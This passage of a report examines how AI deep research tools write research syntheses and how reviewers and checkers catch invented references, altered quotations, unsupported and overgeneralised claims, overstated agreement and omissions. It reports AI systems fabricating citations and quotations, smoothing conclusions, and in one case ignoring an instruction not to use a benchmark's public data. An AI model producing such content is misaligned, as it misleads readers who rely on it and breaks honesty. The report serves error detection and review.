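# Expert review of AI-generated research syntheses: catching fabrication and narrowed attention

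## What an AI-generated synthesis is and what can go wrong with it

A research synthesis combines findings from many sources into an account of current knowledge on a question. Examples include literature reviews, evidence summaries for policymakers, and foresight reports, which gather evidence about what may happen next. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, now write all of these. Many people use a *deep research tool*, an AI product that searches the web in many steps and returns a long report with citations. Google released Gemini Deep Research in late 2024, and OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025.

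The usual safeguard is for an expert, often the author, to read the result before anyone relies on it. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers who write with language models and found that they checked the output constantly, for instance by pasting the title of each suggested paper into Google Scholar. Journals also depend on expert reading when they send review articles to referees, and so do policy bodies. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, count policy briefs among the common uses of these tools. Foresight teams are a newer case. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments*, for example, applies a model to planning future research. All these groups treat expert approval as evidence that a text is reliable. The strength of that evidence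 depends on what goes wrong in such texts and how much of it a reader would notice.

### How a model produces a synthesis

Shi and colleagues describe a deep research tool as a loop in which the tool splits the question into smaller ones, gathers material on each, keeps notes, and writes an answer from the notes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product that uses this loop. A lead agent (a language model with access to tools) plans the research and sends several subagents to search in parallel. They return condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether to search further. When the research is finished, a separate agent goes through the report and adds the citations.

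Omissions begin with the search. In early versions of Anthropic's system, a vague instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led one subagent to research the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Human testers also noticed that the agents tended to choose content farms (websites built to rank high in search results) over academic PDFs. Anthropic says that adding guidance on source quality helped. The testers caught the problem by checking which sources the agents chose, which a reader of the finished report may never do.

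Selection narrows the material further, sometimes on the basis of little information. *ScholarGym* (2026), a test bed for the information-gathering stage, includes one mode that keeps or drops papers based on their metadata alone and another that opens the full text in doubtful cases. The choice of papers can matter more than anything the model does afterwards. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had one model write reviews from a pool of 280 papers on food systems. The model picked the papers for one review and the researchers picked them for another, and the two selections overlapped by only 20%. The first review was mainstream and technocratic, while the second was critical and attentive to power, though nobody had asked for either slant. This was a qualitative comparison on one topic, by researchers with views on it, but they used the same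 prompt and model both times.

The next step is reading the sources, which a tool may do only in part. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A tool that works only from abstracts can miss the conditions under which a result holds, because abstracts often leave out experimental settings and failure cases. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) gives this as the reason its survey-writing system takes notes from full texts.

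*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on extraction. It tested each component of three open-source deep research tools against the input that component had received, so that no component was blamed for a mistake it had inherited. The tools went wrong mainly when merging sources. Components that condensed one document at a time made errors in 1 to 15% of sampled outputs, while those that turned search results into research notes made errors in 47 to 71%. An automated judge identified the errors, which included missing citations as well as false statements, and it matched human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap is far too wide for the judge's mistakes to explain.

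Drafting the report also introduces errors. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three tools, 85% of the errors in the final report originated with the component that assembles it. Most were citation errors, and roughly three in ten of the report's errors were hallucinations, meaning statements that the component's input did not support. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that does not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues also found cases in which a search component fabricated a claim and every later component copied it unchanged.

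Anthropic's design adds citations last, attaching references to sentences that are already written. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that citations in such reports make claims look plausible rather than link them to evidence, but this isn't true of every design. The tool in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) tags each extracted passage with a source identifier and keeps the tag through to the reference list. Tagging makes an invented reference unlikely, but a sentence can still say something that its source passage doesn't support.

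### Six faults in one paragraph

Suppose a deep research tool returns the following paragraph. Every study in it is made up for this illustration.

> Studies agree that later school start times raise pupils' grades. Ostrander and Vell (2021) measured a gain of half a grade in mathematics. Halloway (2019) showed that later starts reduce absence. Brandt (2020) concluded that "later starts improve sleep for all pupils", and Okafor (2022) found that teenagers sleep thirty minutes longer when school begins an hour later.

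Ostrander and Vell never wrote such a paper. This is an *invented reference*, the plainest case of *fabrication*, which is content with no source behind it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 kinds, and fabrication was the largest at 19%. Their category covers invented methods and terms as well as references.

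Halloway's paper exists, but it measured tiredness by questionnaire and has no data on attendance, so the claim is *unsupported*. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes unsupported claims from fabricated references because a test for one can miss the other. A working link, for example, proves only that the page exists. Recent models still often cite real papers for claims they don't support. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six frontier systems whether research questions taken from newly accepted papers had already been studied. The answers described 43 cited papers as a complete or near-complete match for the question. An independent check found that 34 of them did not address several core parts of it. When Zyskind had the models check the same papers separately, they rejected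 31 of the 34 claims, so the overstatement arose more from writing the answer than from an inability to judge the paper.

Brandt's actual sentence was "later starts may improve sleep for some pupils". The paragraph contains an *altered quotation*, which is also fabrication, since nobody wrote the words inside the quotation marks. Smaller changes of this kind happen during editing. Nogueira and colleagues interviewed researchers who complained that AI rewriting slightly changed meanings and moved citations from one idea to another.

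Okafor studied sixty boarders, all aged sixteen, at one school, so a claim about "teenagers" based on that study is an *overgeneralised finding*. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries written by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, even when instructed to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025.

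"Studies agree" is also wrong if, for example, the tool retrieved eight studies of grades, of which four found a gain and four found no change. This error is *overstated agreement*. Singha Roy and colleagues measured it together with overgeneralisation in systems from 2026. They call the combination smoothing, which means drawing a conclusion from several sources that is stronger or broader than those sources warrant. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions, and their automated scoring rated at least 22% of the main conclusions as materially smoothed in every test, and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. They link smoothing partly to shallow reading, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Luna opened few of its cited pages and its conclusions were still among the least smoothed of the seven.

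The sixth fault is an *omission*. A later start also means a later finish. In this example, there is a whole literature on how these changes affect pupils with afternoon jobs and parents who leave early for work, but the paragraph doesn't mention it.

### On the page and off it

Anyone can search for Ostrander and Vell, find nothing and delete the sentence. All fabricated content can be checked this way, because everything the reviewer needs to look up is in the draft. The same is true of Halloway, Brandt and Okafor, but the reviewer has to open the paper.

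Reviewers have no such list for omissions. They could verify every word of a corrected paragraph and never learn of the studies of working pupils, because finding those studies takes either prior knowledge of the field or a new search. Lahlou and colleagues call this the "bias of ignorance" and point out that spotting the gap takes expertise gained by reading the literature, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. When many omissions favour the same periods, places or views over others, the result is *narrowed attention*. The model's own selection of food-systems papers is an example, though each paper in it may have been sound.

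Overstated agreement falls between the two. A reader can see the words "studies agree" and question them, but the evidence against them is in documents that the sentence may not cite. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore search everything the report cites, once for support and once for anything that qualifies or contradicts the claim. This catches conflict among the cited documents, but no check that starts from the report's own references can detect literature that the tool never cited.

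The two kinds of fault are also connected. In the reports that Zhang and colleagues examined, too little searching was the second most common failure, at 16%, and it tended to occur together with confident fabrication. An invented reference may therefore mark a place where the search found nothing. If so, a reviewer who only deletes the reference leaves the gap in the search unfixed.

### Catch rate, false alarm and base rate

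The *catch rate*, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of the errors in a synthesis that a reviewer finds. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct statements that the reviewer marks as wrong. The *base rate* is the share of all statements that were wrong before review. The table gives invented counts for a synthesis of 200 statements.

| | Marked as wrong | Let stand | Total |
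|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct statements | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 21 | 179 | 200 |

The base rate of errors is 20 in 200, or 10%. The reviewer caught 12 of the 20 errors, a catch rate of 60%, and wrongly marked 9 of the 180 correct statements, a false alarm rate of 5%. Of the 179 statements she left unmarked, 8 are wrong, about 4.5%. If she reviewed a better draft at the same two rates, with only 2 wrong statements in 200, she would mark about 11 statements, and on average only about one of those marks would be right. As drafts improve, false alarms come to make up most of the marks, and whoever has to act on the marks may stop taking them seriously.

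The share of unsupported claims differs greatly from tool to tool. Hirsch and colleagues measured how many claims were supported by their cited sources, and found 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. If a reviewer caught 60% of the unsupported claims from each tool, about 17, 29 and 37 of every 100 claims, respectively, would still be unsupported after review. A reviewer can't infer these differences from a report's polish, since TrajectoryKit's reports were competitive with MS-Agent's on a standard score of report quality.

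Readers can learn little from an expert's approval of a draft unless they know her catch rate, the share of faulty drafts in which she finds the fault. Suppose she reviews 100 drafts, half of which have one serious fault, never raises a false alarm, and approves every draft in which she finds nothing wrong. With a catch rate of 90%, she approves the 50 sound drafts and 5 faulty ones, so 9% of the approved drafts are faulty. With a catch rate of 20%, she approves the 50 sound drafts and 40 faulty ones, so 44% are faulty, compared with 50% before review. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, conclude that human-governed collaboration is the most credible way to use AI in research, partly because models produce plausible text faster than they can show it to be correct. How well such collaboration protects against faults depends on the catch rate of the people involved,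 which may fall when they work from a draft that has already shaped their judgment.

A single catch rate can also mislead because it combines different kinds of error. The reviewer in the table, who caught 60%, might have found every invented reference but no overgeneralised findings. A catch rate for omissions is harder to calculate because it requires a count of the errors present. Someone has to decide which missing studies a good synthesis would have included, and whether a neglected literature of forty papers counts as one omission or forty.

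## Checking that references and quotations are real

Fabrication takes less expertise to find than any other fault in a synthesis. But checking for it is dull, and a long report may cite dozens of sources, so it helps to know which checks a script can do.

### Five checks

An *existence* check is a search for the cited work. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, 2025) describes a thorough procedure. The reviewer searches Google Scholar for the reference, then for the full author list, then for the full title, and repeats the searches in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat. If the work still doesn't turn up, the reviewer looks through the cited volume and issue of the journal and searches the publisher's website.

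The reviewer has to find the work itself, because a mention of it elsewhere is weak evidence that it exists. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) studied 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One of these references had already appeared in the reference list of an early version of another paper.

A *metadata match* compares a reference's authors, title, year, journal, volume and pages with those of the real publication. In an example from Ansari, a reference correctly lists nine power-systems researchers who published a paper together in 2020, but its title, volume, issue and page numbers are wrong. A reader who recognises the names may not check the other details.

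An *identifier match* means following a reference's DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper, and comparing the paper it leads to with the reference. When Linardon tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model supplied DOIs for 33 fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Among the real references with a DOI, 38% had the wrong one. Whether a link works therefore doesn't show whether the reference is real.

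Quotations need two more checks. A *quotation match* tests whether the exact words appear in the cited document, and a *page match* tests whether they appear on the cited page.

| Check | What a script can do | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Search scholarly databases for the title and authors | Look for manuals, books and regional journals that the databases don't cover |
| Metadata match | Compare each field with the database record | Decide whether a mismatch is a slip or points to a different work |
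| Identifier match | Open the DOI and compare titles | Find the right work when the DOI is wrong |
| Quotation match | Search the full text for the exact words | Obtain the text, and read it if the pages are scanned images |
| Page match | Search the cited page | Work out whether the number refers to the PDF or the printed page |

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team checked references. The team tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, then searched the cited journal's archives. It stopped as soon as it found the publication, so a reviewer who follows the same steps can often finish early. References that can't be checked because the archive is inaccessible are labelled "unable to check". Keeping them separate helps a reviewer avoid deleting some real sources or accepting some invented ones.

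The five checks show only that a source exists and contains the quoted words. Halloway's paper on tired pupils would pass every check that applies to it, even though it has no data on attendance.

### How often models invent references

In a study by Linardon, GPT-4o wrote six short literature reviews on three mental disorders in June 2025, and 35 of its 176 citations (19.9%) were to works that don't exist. The rate was 6% for major depression, which has an enormous literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. It was 46% in a specialised review of digital treatments for binge eating.

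This result is now dated, since OpenAI has released several generations of models since then. Linardon also gave the model no retrieved sources, so it probably wrote most of the references from memory. An earlier study that Linardon cites found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. The topics differed, but GPT-4o doesn't look like an improvement on GPT-4.

Fabrication rates are far lower in systems that search for sources. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, had GPT-5 review all 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26, another large AI conference. Each review critiqued a single paper rather than synthesizing several, but it came with a reference list. The system searched the web for related work and reread each draft review to flag unsupported claims and incomplete citations.

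Biswas and colleagues ran 100 of the reviews, containing 1,356 citations, through GPTZero's commercial citation checker. It passed 1,346 citations and labelled eight "unsure" and two "fake". The researchers looked up those ten by hand and found that all of them existed. One of the two "fakes" was a technical manual, and the other was a real paper cited with the wrong venue. Nobody looked up the 1,346 citations that passed, so the checker may have missed some invented references. The pilot also does not show whether the newer model, the web search or the rereading produced this result.

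*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, October 2026) supports the same conclusion and covers actual literature reviews. The researchers tested AI tools against a published review whose sources they knew in full, on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. That review drew on 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023, found by searching for that exact phrase, and recorded how each one used the term.

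In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues had the tools repeat this work without access to the review or its database. The four steps were to find the articles, fill in a database row for each, write a synthesis, and propose future research. Five tools were scored on the search. Three tools then did the remaining steps from PDFs of all 102 articles. Two of them, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer. The third, Google's NotebookLM, answers from documents the user uploads. Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one.

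None of the five scored searches or three syntheses contained an invented reference. A sixth search, by NotebookLM, reported a nonexistent article with a DOI belonging to an unrelated paper. Al Kalbani and colleagues had excluded it from the scoring because NotebookLM drew on the benchmark's public dataset despite an instruction not to. Two of the search reports also attached wrong titles to real articles. On this evidence, which covers one topic and one run of each tool, such tools still garble references but seldom invent them.

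### Altered quotations

Al Kalbani and colleagues also checked quotations, which few studies do. Each database row had to include a supporting quotation and the PDF page it came from. A script searched for the words on that page and then in the rest of the article. It ignored hyphenation, line numbers and spacing so that only a change of wording would count as a failure.

Codex supplied 100 quotations, all word for word and on the right page. Claude Code supplied 101, also word for word, but gave three wrong page numbers. NotebookLM also supplied 101, but it dropped or changed words in seven without marking the change. Only 42 of its 94 exact quotations were on the page it gave, even though the script accepted either the PDF page or the printed one.

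All seven altered quotations came from the right article, so a reviewer who skimmed the source would probably have passed them. A script can easily do the word-for-word comparison needed to catch them, which is tiresome to do by hand.

NotebookLM's synthesis contained two quotations, and both were wrong. One had the wrong page number. The other was a sentence attributed to a 2024 article on windstorms in France. It isn't in the article, but it appears word for word in a referee's comment on the manuscript. Someone who pasted the sentence into a search engine might have found that comment, seen the article's title nearby and accepted the quotation. Reviewers therefore have to check quotations against the cited document alone.

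Codex used no quotations in its synthesis. Claude Code used many, and one of the experts checked those in the first two of its ten themes and found them all accurate. The expert had to find each one in the prose, whereas the script could check a whole database. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore suggest asking a tool for a database of quotations and page numbers as well as a synthesis. This is a good suggestion, but it requires full texts that a script can read. All 102 PDFs in this study were machine-readable, and the prompts demanded exact wording, so the results may overstate the tools' usual accuracy.

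### Automated checks on published papers

In *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, Bove (2026) describes how Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper's grammar and formatting. The tool inserted a source that doesn't exist, and Topaz found out when the journal asked about the reference.

Topaz and colleagues then audited 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference, their system retrieved the record behind the stated identifier and scored how closely its text matched the reference. It put mismatches through several filters, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for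 the cited work. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four contained the work, and as a reference error if the work existed under another identifier.

The team counted 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread across 2,810 papers. That is about one reference in 24,000, but the share of papers with a fabricated reference has risen quickly. In 2023 it was one paper in 2,828. By 2025 it had reached one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Review articles, the papers most similar to an AI-generated synthesis, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. The team could not establish the cause, and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of fraudulent papers) may account for part of the rise.

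The system was right in 91% of its "fabricated" verdicts (its precision), but the validation did not estimate what share of fabricated references it caught, according to Practical Neurology. The team also checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, which left out 23% of the total, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the system could detect one only if the reference carried an identifier that belonged to something else or to nothing. Invented references without an identifier went unchecked, so the real number of fabricated references is probably a good deal higher.

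Naddaf and Quill's count supports this. *Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker, took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 across all subjects, ranked them by risk, and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 cited something that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the *Lancet* figure for the same year, even though only those 100 were checked by hand. Differences between fields probably explain some of the gap. Naddaf and Quill cite an analysis of three computer-science conferences that found possible fabrications in 2.6% of papers in 2025, up from about 0.3% a year earlier.

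The published rates range from 55% for GPT-3.5 to 0.004% in the *Lancet* audit, mainly because they measure different things. Linardon's denominator is the citations a model wrote, while Topaz's is every eligible reference in the literature, most of them chosen by human authors. Some researchers count references and others count papers with at least one bad reference, which gives a much larger percentage for the same data. Researchers also define fabrication differently. Ansari's 100 fabrications include a reference to a real paper with three errors in the author list and the wrong conference. Linardon might well have called it real with errors, because he accepted any reference that closely matched a real title and author list. A reviewer can't use any of these rates to predict how a particular draft will fare, because that depends on the tool, whether it searched, and how obscure the topic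 is.

Automated checkers also raise false alarms. Of *Nature*'s 100 most suspicious publications, 22 cited genuine works and 13 were unclear, some of them because they cited regional journals in other languages. Naddaf and Quill list the usual causes: unfamiliar reference styles, missing DOIs, and database records that differ from the publisher's own page. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when faulty references are rare. In the AAAI sample, all ten of the checker's flags were for works that exist. Most of *Nature*'s top 100 were faulty, but they had been ranked as the most suspicious in a larger set.

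An automated checker still saves a lot of work. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, another AI conference, and flagged 9,000, or 1.3%, for people to check. At that rate, a reviewer with 100 references would have one or two to look up by hand, though a poor draft would produce more. Free tools also exist, such as CheckIfExist, an open-source program that looks up references in scholarly databases. An expert has little reason to check by hand that every reference exists when a program can do the first pass, provided that she investigates each flagged reference before concluding that it is fake.

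### What got past expert readers

The NeurIPS references that Ansari studied had all passed peer review, in which three to five experts read each paper. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 conference, and its staff confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. The data come from a company that sells a detection tool, and Ansari was the only person who classified the citations, but anyone can look up the references.

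Reviewers may have missed the fabrications because they hardly looked at the reference lists. Of the 100 fabricated references, 66 were complete inventions, including one credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another reference in the set listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and its identifier as still "to be updated". Ansari argues that the fabrications got through because they combine several kinds of deception, such as a plausible title with a working link to a different paper. Some do, but inattention is a simpler explanation, because placeholders like these wouldn't deceive a reviewer who read them. Ansari also concludes that peer review at these conferences includes no effective check of citations.

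Medicine seems to be similar. Topaz and colleagues point out that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error, which they say confirms "that reference verification is not standard in peer review", as CIDRAP quotes them. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

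Fabricated references and quotations also appear outside journals. Ansari mentions that the consulting firm Deloitte refunded A$98,000 over a report for the Australian government that contained fabricated citations. The refund doesn't show whether anyone tried to look up the citations before the report reached the client. Bove describes a 2026 book about AI and truth in which *The New York Times* found more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotations. The book carried praise from prominent journalists and a foreword by a Nobel laureate, but people who write forewords don't usually check quotations.

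These cases include only the fabricated references that survived review, so they don't show that experts can't spot them. Calculating a catch rate would require a count of all the fabrications present. NeurIPS turned down about 16,000 other submissions that year, and nobody knows how many fake references reviewers noticed in those. More importantly, checking references was apparently not part of the reviewers' job, so the cases show what ordinary review leaves out rather than what an expert would miss if asked to look.

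There is little evidence on directed checks, but the results look better. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find unusual references, then looks them up by hand. Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, says his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers remove a large share. But his company sells the tool, and journals also reject many of the worst manuscripts for other reasons. Neither figure is a catch rate, because nobody knows how many fakes Johnston or the publishers missed.

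A directed check can also fail because it happens too early. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for fabricated papers, found a garbled reference to his own work in a dentistry journal. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped identify possible references and that the team had independently verified all of them. He said the corrupted one got in later, during drafting. Topaz's fake reference was also added late, while a tool was polishing the text. A reviewer who checks the references and then lets a model tidy the prose has to check them again in the final version.

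## Checking that claims are supported by the evidence

After confirming that the references exist, the reviewer still has to compare each claim with its source, which takes longer than looking up a title and requires knowledge of the field. In an experiment reported in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), even experts checking claims in areas where they had published misjudged about four in ten of the test items.

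### What makes a claim hard to check

Huang and colleagues count a claim as supported only if sources cover every factual element of the sentence, any inference from them is valid, and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part of it. They count the whole sentence as contradictory if reliable evidence refutes one part and no equally strong evidence supports that part. They count it as inconclusive if the evidence is missing or conflicts without a clear resolution.

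Long sentences are easy to misjudge under this rule. One report in their collection listed several datasets used to test AI systems and described them all as "multi-hop", meaning that each question requires facts from more than one document. The list was otherwise accurate, but the sentence failed because one of the datasets, Natural Questions, consists mostly of questions that a single document can answer.

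Many claims rest on several papers, or cite none. A report on construction scheduling called reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, the most promising approach for unpredictable conditions, and gave no source. No single document could have settled this claim, so the expert who checked it looked through recent surveys of the field. The surveys often described the method as promising, but few studies had compared it directly with the alternatives, so the expert marked the claim inconclusive.

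A reviewer who checks only the cited source can miss an error, because the source may contain the same error. One report claimed that some researchers have proposed training dedicated models to judge long texts. The paper it cited describes an earlier study that way, but that study trained no such model and used existing language models as judges.

In Al Kalbani and colleagues' test on the Spanish plume literature, one of the AI-written syntheses described the plume as a warm, moist layer of air, an error that also appears in several of the 102 articles. In the original 1968 definition, the plume is warm, dry air lying above a moist layer. A reviewer could find the wrong description in several articles and would have to know the original definition to object.

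Evidence also goes out of date. SciFact, a dataset for testing fact-checking software, contains scientific claims that people have labelled on the basis of paper abstracts. One claim is that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study found no increase, but later studies with longer follow-up found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. The later studies covered a broader range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so it takes judgement to decide whether they contradict the claim.

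Background knowledge can mislead a reviewer. One report in the DeepFact collection stated that 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The trial was not due to finish until December 2025, and the press release the report cited didn't mention it. But other studies have found similar preference rates, so a specialist might well have recognised the figure and accepted it without checking the source.

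### How specialists did on claims with known answers

To test how reliable expert verdicts on such claims were, Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the real ones. They recruited PhD students who had reviewed papers and published as first author in their fields, which ranged from control theory to public health. They chose students because senior researchers in an early trial had often paid less attention to fine detail.

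Each expert wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three deep research tools, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, each answered two of the questions. The expert then picked the report from each tool that they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, so there were presumably five experts.

The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those central to the report's argument and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. For each claim, the expert worked alone and gave a verdict, a short justification and a level of confidence.

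Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were hidden tests. Of these, 23 were sound, narrow statements, each with a citation the researchers had checked. The other 120 were sentences the researchers had altered to make them wrong, copying mistakes they had seen deep research tools make. In one, they swapped the names of two studies, so each was credited with the other's finding. In another, they changed one antibiotic-resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they presented one of several traits linked to language learners' listening scores as the main one. The experts knew there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

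The experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), despite reporting high confidence. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims were wrong, but would also have rejected every sound claim. Accuracy is therefore a poor summary of the experts' performance. The share of wrong claims they caught and the share of sound claims they rejected would be far more informative. Huang and colleagues don't report either figure or break the results down by type of error.

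The experts gave 87 correct verdicts in total, so at least 64 must have been on altered claims. That minimum assumes they accepted all 23 sound claims, and it rises by one for each sound claim they wrongly rejected.

| Sound claims wrongly rejected (of 23) | False alarm rate | Altered claims caught (of 120) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64 | 53% |
| 5 | 22% | 69 | 58% |
| 15 | 65% | 79 | 66% |
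| 23 | 100% | 87 | 73% |

These figures assume that a verdict of "inconclusive" counted as catching an altered claim, as it did when the researchers scored software on the same test set. On that assumption, the experts caught between 53% and 73% of the altered claims. The higher rates are possible only if the experts also raised many false alarms. With 15 false alarms, they would have rejected sound and altered claims at about the same rate, so their verdicts would have carried no information. They probably accepted most of the sound claims, which were narrow and came with a citation. If so, they caught a little over half of the altered claims.

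The altered claims seem to have been wrong rather than debatable. About a month after the main work, the researchers showed the experts the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers, so they could recognise the errors once somebody had pointed them out.

The exact percentage deserves less trust. With 143 items, chance alone could move it by about eight points in either direction, and with so few experts, one careless person could have lowered it considerably. Some altered claims may also have been unusually hard to check. In two of the three examples that Huang and colleagues print, the altered version lacks the source link that the original sentence has. But these experts had advantages that many reviewers lack. They chose the topics and the reports, had a financial reason to be careful, and had to judge every sampled claim.

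A reviewer from slightly outside the topic would probably do worse. In the pilot, specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more errors when they checked a report on a neighbouring branch. Second reviewers working outside their branch often deferred to the first reviewer. This increased agreement but not accuracy, so agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that a claim is sound.

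Checking one difficult claim can take hours, much of it spent finding and reading sources. Better evidence helped the experts more, and their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% after they weighed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers in three further rounds.

Carefully prepared test sets contain similar mistakes. SciFact labels the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The abstract describes a study that found no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but it also mentions a rare mutation that was more frequent in patients than in healthy controls, although the difference could have been due to chance. People accepted an overgeneralised finding here even with the evidence in front of them. Huang and colleagues examined 29 SciFact claims on which their software disagreed with the label, and concluded that the abstract did not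 justify the label for 12 of them. They had an interest in that conclusion, since it improved their software's score.

### Scoring a whole synthesis

Researchers who evaluate AI-written syntheses usually ask experts to rate the whole text instead of judging each claim. Ratings are quicker to collect, but it's hard to tell from them how many errors the experts caught.

Al Kalbani and colleagues had two experts score the Spanish plume syntheses blind. One had led the published review used as the benchmark, and the other studies severe storms and had no part in that review. They rated ten themes in each synthesis on five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, for 300 ratings in all. They gave the same score in 24% of cases and were within one point of each other in 67%.

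The experts disagreed most about Claude Code's synthesis, which the benchmark's lead author scored 4.32 on average and the other expert scored 2.82. They differed much more on its usefulness (4.4 and 2.3) than on its veracity (4.3 and 3.6). They still disagreed about which synthesis was the most accurate. Both gave Codex's synthesis nearly the same veracity score (3.7 and 3.8), but this was the lead author's lowest of the three and the other expert's highest. A single expert's score is therefore weak evidence that one synthesis is more truthful than another.

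Their written comments are more useful, because they identify substantive errors that no check of references or quotations would find and that a reader from another field would have no reason to question. One synthesis used "CIN", the abbreviation for convective inhibition, to mean a capping inversion, the layer of warm air that holds storms back. Another described a warm conveyor belt, a stream of rising air in a weather system, as bringing cooler air. Two of the tools used the wrong terms for "underrunning", in which warm, moist air flows under the capping inversion and can lead to storms. They called it "undercutting" and made up the phrase "edge-of-lid escape".

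All three syntheses also overstated agreement among the articles, although the prompt had forbidden the tools to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. NotebookLM's text included the phrase "absolute consensus", which one expert challenged.

The prompt included an instruction to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. This might have made the experts' work easier, because a reviewer could have seen at once which claims couldn't be checked against a single source. But the prompt didn't define the labels, and both experts found them unclear. The benchmark's lead author also complained that with some of the cleverer passages "you can't tell whether the insight is clever or not".

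The known errors in the three syntheses are those that at least one of two very well-informed readers noticed. Nobody established the total number of errors, so the study can't show what share the readers caught.

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, but it usefully includes human-written summaries. Ten headache specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word summary on one clinical question, and three language models answered the same questions using PubMed abstracts. The specialists then scored anonymous summaries on questions other than their own, deducting a point for each flaw.

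The specialists' summaries averaged 9.14 out of 10 for correctness, and those by Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 or before, averaged 9.12. The reviewers deducted fewer points for fabricated content from Sonnet than from their own colleagues. The colleagues may have written things that the evidence didn't support, or the reviewers may have marked true statements as fabricated. There were no known answers to check the deductions against, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

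### Checking claims against code and logs

Reviewers might do better with access to all the underlying evidence, which Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave them in *FARS*. FARS is a system that designs AI experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results without human help. It produced 166 papers, and 55 volunteers wrote 282 valid reviews covering 140 of them.

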